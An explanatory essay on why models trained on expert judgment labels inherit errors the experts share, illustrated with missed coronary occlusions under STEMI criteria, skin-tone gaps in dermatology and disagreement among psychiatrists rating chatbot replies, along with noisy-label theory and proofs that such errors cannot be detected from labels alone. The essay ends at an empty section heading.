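# Learning the true target when expert training labels share systematic errors

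## Targets, labels and the errors experts share

Many AI systems learn their task from experts. A hospital may train a program to read X-rays on thousands of images that radiologists have already read, and the program learns to reproduce their conclusions. Companies that build chatbots similarly pay specialists to rate answers. This works well when the experts are mostly right and their mistakes are scattered. But when a whole profession misjudges the same kind of case, the program learns the mistake too, and a test that compares its answers with the experts' answers counts the mistake as correct. Getting a model to predict the truth despite such shared errors is a problem in statistics and medicine, and for anyone who supervises an AI system that knows more than they do.

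The underlying method is supervised learning. Developers assemble a large set of examples, each of which pairs a description of a case (an image, a text, a row of measurements) with a label, the answer the model is trained to give. The model makes a prediction for each example, and a training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to bring the next prediction closer to the label. After many repetitions, the model predicts these labels well and, if training succeeds, also predicts the labels that new cases would have received. Because the algorithm compares predictions only with labels, the labels are its only source of information about the correct answers.

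### A blocked artery and its records

This section uses one medical example to define its terms. Many heart attacks happen because a clot closes an artery that feeds the heart muscle. If the artery is completely blocked, doctors want to reopen it at once; if some blood still passes, the patient can usually wait. The first test is an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. For about thirty years doctors have checked the ECG for "ST elevation", a raised stretch of the trace that must reach a set height in millimetres. Patients who meet the criteria are diagnosed with a "STEMI" and go straight to the catheter laboratory, where a cardiologist injects dye into the arteries and watches on X-ray whether blood gets through (an angiogram). Other heart-attack patients are diagnosed with a "non-STEMI" and often reach the laboratory much later.

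The **target** is the fact about a case that the model should predict, here whether the artery is blocked. A **judgment label** records what an expert concluded, such as the word "STEMI" in the patient's chart. An **outcome label** records what later happened or what a more direct measurement showed, such as the angiogram result. A **proxy** is any recorded quantity that stands in for the target. ST elevation is a proxy for a blocked artery, but a 2026 scoping review, *Evidence for Electrocardiographic Patterns Identifying Acute Coronary Occlusion*, found it inadequate, with the criteria catching only 44 to 72 percent of blockages.

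These things can differ widely. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24,511 people who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain, 467 of whom had a blockage. The standard criteria, applied to each ECG by a computer, detected 23 percent of the 467. An AI model trained on more than 18,000 ECGs, with angiogram findings as labels, detected 52 percent with no more false alarms than the criteria. Under the judgment labels, 199 of the 467 patients had a final diagnosis of STEMI and 206 of non-STEMI. The sample leans towards hard cases, because ambulance crews took patients with an obvious STEMI directly to specialist care. In three earlier studies pooled together, the criteria detected 43 percent of blockages. The company that makes the model is listed among the paper's affiliations, though it took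 no part in classifying the patients.

Even here, establishing the target took some work. For many patients, a national register or the angiogram itself established it. For some who never had an angiogram, Lindow and colleagues relied on a very high blood level of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. For 22 patients who died within three days without an angiogram, reviewers went back to the ECG, the test under study, and classed 15 as blocked. A **verified case** is one whose target a trusted method has established independently of the experts' judgment. This includes patients with a clear angiogram film but excludes the 15 classed from their ECGs.

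An accurate outcome label can also differ from the target. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem at child-abuse hotlines. Staff must judge whether a child is at risk, but the models that assist them predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. The recorded outcome leaves out children who are at risk but whom a milder intervention would protect.

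### Three ways for an expert to be wrong

Suppose ten cardiologists read the same few hundred ECGs. One of them, at the end of a night shift, misses an obvious abnormality. That is a **random error**, a mistake that neither the features of the case nor the other readers' mistakes help to predict. Another calls every borderline trace positive. That is a personal bias, which is predictable once one knows the reader but is peculiar to that reader. A **shared error** is a mistake that most experts make on the same cases, and those cases form the profession's **blind spot**. For doctors who read ECGs strictly by the millimetre criteria, blocked arteries without ST elevation are a blind spot. Asking more colleagues reduces the effect of a random error, and of a personal bias if the others do not share it, but on the blind spot the extra colleagues give the same wrong answer.

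Real experts seldom all make the same error. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed photographs of 46 skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light. Specialists and generalists thus shared a tendency to err more often on the same kind of case, but they were far from unanimous, and most of the mistakes on dark skin had nothing to do with skin tone. The dermatologists' most common first answer was correct only 48 percent of the time, so a vote among them would have returned the wrong disease about as often as the right one. Diagnosing from a photograph without a medical history is harder than diagnosing in a clinic.

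### How a profession comes to share an error

Shared training is the obvious cause of shared errors. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and similar patients, and Groh and colleagues cite earlier research that found few images of dark skin in dermatology textbooks and residency programmes. In their data, primary-care doctors who saw mostly white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light. Among dermatologists, Groh and colleagues found no link between patient mix and this gap in accuracy.

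A similar pattern appears in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 16 studies and found lower accuracy on darker skin in 11, higher accuracy in three and no significant difference in two. One of the three findings of higher accuracy came after a medical school had added many more images of darker skin to its curriculum, as one would expect if training were to blame. But the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence overall as very low, and none of the studies took place where most patients have dark skin. So nobody yet knows how much of the gap comes from lack of exposure and how much from diseases being harder to see on darker skin.

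Ding and colleagues suggest that the diagnostic signs themselves may also be at fault. Doctors learn to treat redness as a sign of inflammation, but redness is easiest to see on pale skin. Even a doctor who applies such a sign carefully will make more mistakes on patients who differ from those earlier doctors used to define it. Grading scales can have the same flaw. For example, researchers developed the scale for arthritis in knee X-rays decades ago using white British patients.

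The best-documented cause in the heart-attack case is missing feedback. McLaren, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *From STEMI to occlusion MI*, point out that hospitals audit, teach and give feedback only on patients whose ECG met the criteria. They cite a pooled analysis of 40,777 non-STEMI patients. A delayed angiogram showed that a quarter of them had a completely blocked artery, and these patients died at nearly twice the rate of those with an open artery. Their doctors had little chance to learn of the mistake. The teaching site Emergency Medicine Cases explains that a patient without ST elevation is "non-STEMI" by definition, even if the artery is blocked. Hospitals therefore don't revise the discharge diagnosis after a miss, though they do after a false alarm.

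Hospital records partly support this. In *Door-to-Balloon Time Outperforms ST-Segment Elevation*, Nunes de Alencar, Meyers and colleagues (2025) examined the final diagnoses of 410 heart-attack patients. The diagnosis agreed with the state of the artery in 74 percent of cases and with the ECG criteria in 82 percent. It agreed most often, in 94 percent of cases, with treatment speed, when patients who reached the laboratory within two hours were classed as "STEMI" and the rest as "non-STEMI". The researchers argue that cardiologists choose the label to match the treatment time, under pressure from hospital quality targets. Another explanation fits the numbers about as well. A doctor who recognises a blockage from subtler signs may treat the patient faster and afterwards write "STEMI", so that speed and label both follow from the doctor's belief. Under either explanation, a blockage that everyone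 overlooked tends to be recorded as a non-STEMI treated at the normal pace.

Supplying the feedback seems to help. McLaren and colleagues report that the time from ECG to the call for the catheter laboratory fell by 20 minutes after one emergency department combined a lecture on the subtler signs with a weekly review of ECGs sent to all its physicians. Much of this literature comes from a small group of researchers. Meyers and Smith, who have campaigned to replace the STEMI criteria, co-wrote the Swedish study, the study of final diagnoses and the article on feedback. However, the American College of Cardiology also concedes in its expert consensus that the criteria miss a significant minority of blockages.

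### The label as a measurement

Survey researchers and psychologists have dealt with fallible answers for a long time, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry their approach over to training data. A label, on this view, is a reading from an instrument, and the instrument happens to be a person. In its simplest form the model is

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

where Y is the label one person gives to one item on one occasion and μ is the item's true value. The other terms are error. β belongs to the item and affects everyone who labels it, ρ is the labeller's own standing tendency, and σ is whatever happened on the day, such as fatigue or distraction. (For yes-or-no labels the sum sets the probability of a correct answer.) The terms correspond fairly well to the kinds of error above: σ is random error, ρ is personal bias, and a shared error sits in β. Chew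 and colleagues illustrate β with a made-up claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. The claim is false, and both of their imaginary labellers mark it "unverifiable", twice.

Estimating the terms requires a value for μ. The data came from four people who labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, and who two months later judged the pooled labels and explanations. Chew and colleagues had no independent truth, so they used the consensus label as μ and counted every departure from it as an error. Ambiguous items then had about nine times the odds of error, but this figure is partly an artefact, because the measure of ambiguity came from the same labels. More importantly, if all four people make the same mistake, the calculation records no error, so the two coffee labellers would come out as accurate.

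In the framework's second version, each labeller has their own true value, which is the common value μ plus a term δ for how that person understands the item. Someone who finds sarcasm offensive and someone who does not may both be labelling without error. Chew and colleagues looked at who accepted whose labels and found stable differences between items, between people and between pairs of people. They concluded that the second version suited their sentences better. They also caution that two people may agree reliably because they share a rule of thumb or learned from the same guidelines, which matters when the labellers are experts.

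### Whether there is a fact to get wrong

Which version applies depends on whether the label has a single fact behind it. The artery label clearly does, because the vessel was open or closed regardless of what any cardiologist thought. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, recalls the standard example from Francis Galton's 1907 report of a livestock fair, where the crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds. We know the crowd was accurate only because the ox was also weighed, at 1,198 pounds.

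Experts can also be wrong about pain, but their errors are harder to verify. A doctor who looks at a nearly normal X-ray and concludes that the knee cannot hurt much is making a claim about the patient's experience, which the patient is in a better position to judge. The patient's report is still an imperfect measurement. People use a ten-point scale differently from one another, and the same person may answer four in the morning and six at night for much the same ache. The target therefore exists apart from expert opinion, but no test comparable to an angiogram can verify it, and the best available check is to question the patient carefully.

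The target is harder to define for the quality of a therapist's reply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, January 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written replies to invented messages from people in distress. After a 90-minute session practising with the scale together, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences among the replies rather than among the raters. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers usually call anything under 0.40 poor. Agreement ranged from 0.087, for whether the reply made the limits of an AI clear, to 0.295 for the best factor. The psychiatrists disagreed more over replies about suicide than over replies about attention disorders.

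The raw scores help explain the 0.087. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, the strict rater explained that a high mark required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional, which few replies did. The lenient rater was satisfied if a reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Because the strict rater's scores barely varied, there was little variation for the other raters to agree with, so the low figure is due in good part to one person's rule. It also comes from only three raters, all trained in the United States, and should not be generalized far beyond them.

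If the three psychiatrists were answering one question with one right answer, at least one of them was wrong much of the time, though we can't tell from the scores which one; if they were answering different questions, perhaps none was wrong. The scores can't settle which explanation is right, because a harsh marker (ρ) and a person with a different standard (δ) produce the same column of 2s. The interviews suggest that the psychiatrists were answering different questions. Jafari and colleagues go further and call the disagreement principled throughout, with measurement error playing no real part. The study design can't support that claim, because each psychiatrist scored each reply only once and nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves.

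Agreement is no easier to interpret. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at various levels of suicide risk. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.147 overall for the three psychiatrists, and AI judges given the same instructions agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. The tasks differ in several ways, most notably in that these clinicians used a detailed rubric that settles the disputed question by rule. Under the rubric, a chatbot that fails to mention that it is an AI is "suboptimal" with low potential for harm. The clinicians could agree by applying this rule, so the 0.77 has no bearing on whether users are in fact safer when a chatbot discloses that it is an AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who favour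 learning from experts where they are consistent, acknowledge that consistency can also come from "shared erroneous beliefs".

When the American psychiatric manual introduced explicit diagnostic checklists in 1980, the expectation, according to *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, was that doctors would first learn to agree on diagnoses and that research would then show the categories to be real diseases. Agreement improved, but research did not confirm the categories.

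### When the label is the standard

An opposing view is that some labels are not measurements at all. Kucharski gives the example of LIBOR, an interest rate that was an average of estimates submitted by banks. Traders tried to predict it, and a model could do so well or badly, but the average could not miss the true LIBOR because it was itself the rate.

In therapy, the argument is stronger than it may look, because professions make their own norms. What a professional owes a person in distress, including how plainly an AI should state its limits, is one of those norms. A psychiatrist can fall short of the standard, but it is much less clear what it would mean for the whole profession to be mistaken about its own standard. On this view, there is no μ separate from the ratings. Bentley and colleagues take a similar position in practice when they write that a valid safety benchmark must align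 with expert clinicians as the reference standard. Jafari and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same premise. One of their psychiatrists remarked, "There's no blood test for a good response", and they infer that pressing experts into a single answer would create a false consensus.

However, the argument covers only part of what the ratings are for. A reply to a suicidal person also has effects, such as whether the person seeks help and whether they are alive a year later. One of the psychiatrists worried that a reassuring reply might feel supportive but delay treatment for years. That is a prediction, and a whole profession can get a prediction wrong. A single "quality" score mixes the norm for a good reply with a prediction of the reply's effects, and the claim that experts cannot collectively err holds only for the norm.

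The STEMI label shows what can happen when a definition replaces a fact. The criteria define STEMI by ST elevation, so nobody can miss a STEMI in a patient without it, even if an artery is blocked. *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* objects that this makes the ECG reader's interpretation, rather than the angiogram, the final test for the disease. A defender could answer that STEMI was only ever a sorting rule for emergency rooms, that it is simple, and that guidelines still use it. The defender could also cite a 2026 review, *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, which treats it as an open question whether finding and treating blockages without ST elevation earlier improves patients' outcomes. If the label is meant to decide who goes to the catheterization laboratory tonight, then the blocked artery is itself a proxy, and the target is whether reopening it immediately would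 help the patient.

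## What a model learns from labels that share an error

When the target is a fact, such as whether an artery is blocked, a model can't distinguish between cases that look the same in the records it receives. Experts' mistakes on such a group affect the model only through the share of its cases that they label "yes". If the experts are wrong only occasionally, the model can still make the best decision the records allow, and make it more consistently than they do. If they are wrong often enough, the model makes the worse decision for the whole group.

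### The share of cases that experts label "yes"

Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and experts called 12 of them ill and 88 healthy. The model can't tell these patients apart, so it must give them all the same probability of illness, q. In one common form of training, the penalty for each patient is the squared distance between q and the label, with "ill" counted as 1 and "healthy" as 0. The total is

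12(1 − q)² + 88q²

and it is smallest at q = 0.12. The logarithmic penalty common in modern classifiers has its minimum at the same point. With more patients the model estimates the 12 percent more precisely, but the estimate does not move towards the share of patients who are actually ill.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the relation between the two shares. For patients with a given record, let p be the true probability of illness, m the experts' miss rate (the share of ill patients they call healthy) and a their false-alarm rate (the share of healthy patients they call ill). The share that experts call ill is then

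s = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a

The first term covers the ill patients the experts correctly call ill, and the second covers the healthy ones they wrongly call ill. A model fitted to judgment labels estimates s, but the doctor who uses it wants p.

### When the right decision survives

Often a user only needs a decision, "ill" if the probability is above one half and "healthy" otherwise. The gap between s and p then does no harm as long as both are on the same side of one half. If experts err equally often on the ill and the healthy, so that m and a both equal some rate e, the formula rearranges to

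s − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

While e is below one half, the factor (1 − 2e) is positive, and the model makes the same decisions as it would have after training on the truth, but with less confidence. At one half, the labels carry no information. Above one half, every decision on that kind of case reverses. Here e is the error rate for each kind of case, not the overall average. Experts who are right 95 percent of the time may still be wrong about 70 percent of patients with one rare presentation, and a model trained on their labels will then reverse its decision for every patient with that presentation.

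Experts with a blind spot usually err in one direction, however, and then the one-half rule is too lenient. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, derived the general condition. If illness is the more likely diagnosis (p above one half) and m + a is below 1, the right decision survives when

(2p − 1)(1 − m − a) > m − a

Suppose 60 percent of a group of patients are ill, and the experts never label a healthy patient ill. The condition then holds only if they miss fewer than one in six of the ill patients. If they miss one in five, only 48 percent of the group is labeled ill, so the model calls every patient in the group healthy, even though only 12 percent of the labels are wrong. The one-half rule is exact only if the experts mislabel ill and healthy patients at the same rate, or if the record determines the diagnosis, so that p is 0 or 1.

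Research on noisy labels often starts from a weaker condition. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) assumes that m + a stays below 1 for every case, so a label always carries some information about the truth. Its example of an error-prone case is a blurry X-ray. Blur makes a reader less sure and pushes the error rate towards that of a coin toss, whereas a blind spot can push it much further. Even when the condition holds, the decision can be wrong, as in the 60 percent example, where m + a is only 0.2.

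Menon and colleagues also prove that, even with equal error rates, only the cut-off at one half carries over from true labels to noisy ones. This matters in medicine, where a doctor may want to act on a much smaller probability. Suppose the doctor acts at 10 percent and experts err on 10 percent of cases in each direction. Then s = 0.1 + 0.8p, so every patient with any risk scores above 10 percent. The correct cut-off would be 18 percent, but calculating it requires knowing the experts' error rate.

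### Why random errors wash out

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) showed in *Who Said What* how much random label error a model can tolerate. They trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard benchmark. With correct labels, the network misread 1.01 percent of the test images. When they changed each training label to a random other digit with probability one half, the error rate rose only to 2.29 percent, and when they changed 80 percent of the labels, it was 8.23 percent. The network can still learn the correct digits because the wrong labels are spread over nine digits, which leaves the correct label the most common. With half the labels changed, half of the 4s are still labeled "4", and each of the other nine digits gets less than 6 percent of the labels. With 80 percent changed, the correct digit still has 20 percent of the labels and each wrong one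 has about 9 percent.

Guan and colleagues say this result holds "provided the teacher's errors are random". If every mislabelled 4 became a 9, the network would start labelling 4s as 9s once the error rate passed one half. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) shows more generally that the error rate at which this happens depends on how many wrong labels the errors are spread over. With k equally likely wrong labels, the correct label remains the most common while the error rate is below k/(k + 1). That limit is 90 percent when errors are spread evenly over nine wrong digits, but 50 percent when there is only one wrong label, as in a yes-or-no diagnosis.

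Random label errors can still make a rigid model less accurate, even with plenty of training data. In a simulation by Cannings and colleagues with 30 percent of the labels flipped, two flexible methods came close to the lowest possible error rate, 7.0 percent, as the data grew. Linear discriminant analysis did not, because it builds its boundary from the averages of the labelled groups, and the flipped labels had shifted those averages.

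### A thousand patients

This example uses invented numbers to show both random and shared errors. Five experts diagnose 1,000 patients, of whom 800 are ordinary and can be diagnosed from their records. Of these 800, 200 are ill, and each expert misdiagnoses a random 10 percent of the 800, independently of the others. The other 200 patients are atypical and look alike in the records. Of these, 120 are ill, and all five experts miss the same 96. They catch the other 24 from an unrecorded cue, perhaps the patient's colour, and correctly diagnose the 80 who are healthy.

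| | Correct on ordinary (800) | Correct on atypical (200) | Correct on all 1,000 | Agreement with majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 90% | 52% | 82.4% | 92.2% |
| Majority of five experts | 99.1% | 52% | 89.7% | 100% |
| Model trained on expert labels | 100% | 40% | 88.0% | 96.9% |
| Model trained on the truth | 100% | 60% | 92.0% | 81.7% |

On the 800 ordinary patients, the model learns from the experts without copying their occasional mistakes. The experts label 90 percent of the ill patients and 10 percent of the healthy patients as ill. Because the first figure is above one half and the second is below it, the model classifies all 800 correctly. A single expert classifies 720 correctly. A majority vote of five experts gets about 793 right, because three experts are rarely wrong about the same patient.

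The experts label only 24 of the 200 atypical patients "ill", or 12 percent, so the model classifies all of them as healthy, which is correct for 80 and wrong for 120. Since 60 percent are actually ill, a model trained on the true labels would classify them all as ill and be correct for 120. The experts' labels are wrong for 96 of the 200 patients, or 48 percent. Although that is less than half, the decision reverses because every error falls on an ill patient, and the experts' miss rate of 80 percent is far above the limit of one in six.

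The expert-trained model does worse here than the experts, at 40 percent against 52. It repeats their misses but lacks the unrecorded cue that let them catch 24 ill patients. Its overall accuracy is still 5.6 points higher than a single expert's, so a hospital that looked only at this figure would see an improvement. But the model finds 200 of the 320 ill patients, while the expert finds 204. The gain comes mostly from 60 healthy ordinary patients whom the expert wrongly calls ill and the model classifies correctly. The truth-trained model finds all 320 ill patients but raises 80 false alarms.

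The usual ways of improving labels do not help. If the hospital trains on the majority vote instead of single opinions, the shares for the ordinary patients become 99.1 and 0.9 percent, but the share for the atypical ones stays at 12 percent and the model makes the same decisions as before. A model trained on single opinions would also learn the same thing if each expert missed a different 96 people, because the share would still be 12 percent. The majority vote would then recognise only about seven of the 120, fewer than the 24 each expert recognises alone.

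The hospital could instead lower the cut-off to 10 percent. With majority labels, the atypical patients (who score 12 percent) would then count as ill, the healthy ordinary ones (0.9 percent) would not, and accuracy would rise to 92.0 percent. This works only because the experts caught a few of the atypical patients. Had they missed all 120, the model would score the atypical group lower than healthy ordinary patients. The hospital would also need a reason to choose 10 percent, and its test results would be evidence against that choice.

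### Scores against expert labels

In practice developers don't have the true answers, so they test models against the experts' answers. In the last column of the table, the model with the blind spot scores 96.9 percent on this test and the better model scores 81.7 percent. The first model agrees with the experts on about 176 of the 200 atypical patients, and the second on about 24. A developer who picked the higher score would pick the worse model, and with a gap of 15 points would have little reason to doubt the choice.

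The faulty model also agrees with the panel more often than a single expert does (92.2 percent), even though the expert's own vote counts towards the majority. A company could truthfully advertise that its model matches specialists better than they match one another. A larger panel would not expose the problem. With very many experts, individual slips on ordinary patients no longer affect the majority vote, and the two scores become 97.6 and 82.4 percent, as far apart as before.

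Random errors in the test labels have the opposite effect and make a good model look bad. A network that read every digit correctly would score about 50 percent if half the test labels were random mistakes. This is a good reason to test against a careful consensus, as Guan and colleagues did when they moved from digits to diabetic eye disease. Their doctors agreed with each other on an image's grade only 55.4 percent of the time, and a doctor who saw the same image again later repeated the first grade only 70.7 percent of the time. For the test images, three retinal specialists discussed each disagreement until they agreed. Discussion can catch an oversight by one specialist, but not a mistake that all three make.

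Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, set a limit on how well any training method can recover the right decisions from the same labels. They measure how strongly the labels at each point indicate the true answer, which is zero wherever the best decision under the labels differs from the best decision under the truth. If such cases make up a share ε of the total, then in the worst case any method that learns from these labels alone has an extra error rate of at least ε/2 on yes-or-no questions, however much data it gets. Ordinary training that ignores the problem has an extra error rate of at most about ε, given enough data. In the example, ε is 20 percent, so the worst-case minimum is 10 percentage points. The actual loss is only 4 points, because the records contain little information about atypical patients to begin with. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification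 with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, find a similar minimum, proportional to the average error rate, unless the learner has some clean samples or makes strong assumptions.

### Formulas that beat the judge they copy

A model of an expert can outperform the expert. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their 11 scores on a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. Across all 861 patients, 86 percent of these formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist they were fitted to. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas.

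Goldberg's explanation is that people "have their days". A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different occasions, whereas a formula always gives it the same rating. The formula keeps the judge's policy and drops the inconsistency. The group results fit this account, since the average of all 29 ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses and a formula fitted to that average correlated 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula had little left to improve. A formula fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, though Goldberg tested it on the same patients he used to fit it. Errors that the psychologists shared may explain part of the gap between 0.35 and 0.46. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges have a common misconception about some piece of information, the formula will weight it wrongly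 too. The study could not have detected every such misconception, because the diagnoses were themselves judgments made in hospitals and clinics.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that distilling the judge's wisdom only partly explains why a formula fitted to a judge's predictions works. If it were the full explanation, the fitted weights should do better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and a colleague tested this by drawing weights at random and fixing only their direction, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. In one study, students at Illinois had predicted other students' first-year grades, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Formulas fitted to those predictions reached 0.50, random weights 0.51 and equal weights 0.60. The judges' main contribution was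 knowing which facts matter and in which direction, and the exact weights hardly mattered.

Some shared errors reduce accuracy more than others. If a profession gives a useful indicator somewhat too little weight, its judgments lose little accuracy, and so does a model fitted to them. Ignoring an indicator or reading it backwards reduces accuracy more, and a formula fitted to the judgments reproduces the mistake by giving the indicator a weight near zero or with the wrong sign. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, noted its features and then rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to survival using the same noted features did predict it. Fitting a formula to the severity ratings would only have made a nearly uninformative judgment more consistent.

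Consistency alone is still useful in many settings. Armstrong's (2001) review of such formulas, *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, identifies three studies in which they improved companies' production decisions.

### Experiments with structured errors

Most experiments on label errors corrupt the labels at random, and Chew and colleagues observe that existing methods tend to treat errors as either random or adversarial. Some methods assume that annotators have no blind spots. For example, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues (2026) assume in *When Annotators Disagree* that every annotator is right more than half the time about each class, and that error rates do not depend on the individual image.

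*Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (2023) tested label errors that run in one direction. The researchers used 1,000 chest X-rays of children, half with pneumonia, and changed between 5 and 25 percent of the training labels to create only false positives, only false negatives or a mixture. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. An ordinary network had an AUC between 65 and 79 percent. Adding a penalty for giving different answers to two altered copies of the same image raised the range to between 75 and 84 percent. The direction of the errors made no significant difference.

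The answer to the title's question is hopeful, but for a mild kind of bias. The researchers chose the mislabelled images at random, so nothing visible in an X-ray made an error more likely, and the errors were not concentrated in any recognisable group of children. They also used correctly labelled images to tune the strength of the penalty, and a hospital with biased readers might not have such images. They expect a bias common to all readers to be nearly impossible to correct and to leave a model "accurate but biased".

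A test from April 2026 comes closer to a shared error. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training of deep learning-based echocardiography*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline the chambers and muscle of the heart on ultrasound images. They added errors to the outlines in a growing share of the images. The errors were either random or always of the same kind, such as counting the heart muscle as part of the chamber it surrounds. Consistent errors reduced performance more than random ones, but the network still performed fairly well until about half the images were affected, as expected from the one-half rule, since the affected images were again a random selection.

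Islam and colleagues tried to repair the labels during training by flagging suspicious outlines and replacing them with the network's own predictions. They compared the flawed training outlines with the originals before and after the repair, on a scale where 1 is a perfect overlap. When the error always left part of the main chamber unmarked, the flawed outlines started at 0.68. The repair raised them to 0.94 when an eighth of the images had the error, to 0.75 when a quarter did, and to only 0.69 when half did. The repair probably helped less as the error became more common because the network had by then learned the error, so its predictions repeated it. Both experiments trained on 1,000 images or fewer, and language models, which start with knowledge from earlier training, may respond differently to structured errors.

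A low error rate is reassuring only if the errors are spread out. Islam and colleagues regard their high error rates as a worst case because annotation errors typically affect less than 10 percent of the data. In the example of the thousand patients, the shared error affects only 96 labels, or 9.6 percent, yet it makes the model miss every atypical patient who is ill.

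## Why expert labels alone cannot reveal a shared error

The hospital with a thousand patients could repair its model if it knew which 96 labels of atypical patients were wrong. It can't learn this from the labels, however many experts it asks, because experts who made no mistake on those patients would have produced the same labels.

### Moving an error into the truth

The argument has three premises:

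1. Each label is the truth about a case plus an expert's error.
2. The data contain the labels and the case records, but never the truth or an error by itself.
3. The errors may take any values, and one expert's errors may resemble another's.

Suppose three radiologists measure a tumour at 21, 23 and 25 millimetres. If it is really 23 millimetres across, their errors are −2, 0 and +2. If it is really 30, their errors are −9, −7 and −5. In general, if f is the truth and e is one expert's error, then for any number h

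f + e = (f + h) + (e − h)

Adding h to the truth and subtracting it from every expert's error therefore leaves all the labels unchanged. A method that uses only labels and records gives the same answer in both situations, so if the right answers differ, it is wrong in at least one. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that this also holds for methods that make random choices or train any number of models on the labels.

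The shift leaves the experts' disagreements unchanged too. Each radiologist's reading differs from the next by two millimetres, whatever the tumour's size. The readings show how far each radiologist is from the group's average, but not how far the average is from the truth. Li and Cai point out that this unknown distance also affects which radiologist to trust. If the tumour measures 30 millimetres, the radiologist who said 25 is the most accurate of the three, but if it measures 18, the one who said 21 is.

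With yes-or-no labels, the equivalent step is to reverse the true label for a group of patients, so that every expert's wrong answer about them counts as right. The table shows this for the 96 atypical patients whom all five experts called healthy. Both models in the table classify the 800 ordinary patients correctly.

| | If the 96 are ill | If the 96 are healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical patients who are ill | 120 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
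| Accuracy of one expert | 82.4% | 92.0% |
| Accuracy of a model that calls all atypical patients healthy | 88.0% | 97.6% |
| Accuracy of a model that calls all atypical patients ill | 92.0% | 82.4% |

The hospital's labels are the same in both columns, but the model that is better in one column is worse in the other. Both columns are plausible, since experts might well be right about 82 or 92 percent of patients. The five experts also agree about all 200 atypical patients, so there is no disagreement to investigate. Statisticians would say that the number of ill patients is not **identified**, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind, together with the stated assumptions, would not determine it.

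### A panel's votes fit any prevalence

The range of possible answers is as wide as it could be. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study panels of language models that label texts, for example as toxic or harmless, but their proof applies to any panel that votes yes or no. Let θ be the prevalence, the share of cases for which "yes" is the true answer. Let p(u) be the share of all cases that receive a particular pattern of votes u, such as "yes, yes, no". Let q₁(u) be the share among true cases and q₀(u) the share among false ones. Then

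p(u) = (1 − θ)q₀(u) + θq₁(u)

The analyst sees only p. Suppose true and false cases produce each vote pattern at the same rate, so that q₀ and q₁ both equal p. The right-hand side then equals p(u) for every θ, so the votes are compatible with any prevalence from 0 to 100 percent.

In this solution the votes are unrelated to the truth, and the panel members agree only because they all respond to the same irrelevant feature. The proof therefore has to allow their errors to depend on one another. If the members erred independently and their votes were unrelated to the truth, they would agree no more often than chance, which would usually be inconsistent with the data.

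Assuming that experts give ill patients at least as many yes votes as healthy ones does not rule out the same solution, because the assumption permits a tie. Chen and colleagues check several versions of this assumption, including one in which more yes votes never make illness less likely, and each leaves the full range open. Requiring strictly more votes for ill patients excludes an exact tie but hardly narrows the range, because the average difference could be a thousandth of a vote.

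Assuming a minimum gap does narrow the range of possible prevalences. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, each case receives five votes, of which 2.84 on average are yes. If true cases average at least half a yes vote above that figure and false cases at least half a vote below it, their formulas put the prevalence between 19 and 85 percent. But the half-vote minimum can't be determined from the votes, even with more cases. Under the weak assumptions alone, a method that always reports an interval and captures the true prevalence 95 percent of the time must report the whole range, 0 to 100 percent, at least 90 percent of the time.

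### Two worlds with opposite best decisions

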